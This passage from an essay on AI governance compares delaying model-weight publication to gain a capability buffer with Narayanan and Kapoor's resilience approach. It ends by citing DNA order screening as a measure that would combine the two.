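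The length of the buffer depends on the quickest way for others to get the capability. If they have to train their own model, the formula for C(t) implies that a hundredfold cost reduction would take a small group one to four years. If someone publishes the weights of a similar model, the buffer is only a few months. Delaying publication could therefore add more time than any realistic attempt to slow algorithmic progress, which is the best argument for the kind of limited delay that the United States and China would have to agree on.

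A buffer is also useless if nobody notices when it begins. Toner's approach depends on the leading developers testing for dangerous capabilities and telling governments what they find, and on officials then acting quickly. For example, the developers' early warning about the cryptography findings of December 2026 gave other organisations some time to change their encryption. Preparing for a biological threat would take much longer, and it is unclear who would pay for it.

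The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of controlling access. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that non-proliferation is very hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and the cost keeps falling. They add that even partly successful non-proliferation does damage because it concentrates AI in a few companies, so a failure at one affects everybody. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from misuse.

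In their view, most defences belong close to where the harm would occur rather than inside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can check the sender's address, the links and thousands of similar messages. Such defences work whether the attacker uses an open model, a closed model or no AI.

Their approach suits dangers that come as many small attacks, because defenders can learn from the early ones, but it is much less suitable when the first successful attack could kill millions of people. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will create such dangers as suddenly as Barnett fears, partly because they expect people and institutions to adopt new abilities slowly. The speed of AI progress in 2026 makes that expectation harder to rely on, although organisations can change slowly even when the models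 they use improve quickly.

Governments can combine these approaches. Mandatory screening of DNA orders, for example, would add resilience and be a good use of a buffer, and it would still help if a ban on dangerous training failed. A model that can design a pathogen would be less useful to anyone who has to order the DNA, whether they trained, downloaded or rented the model.
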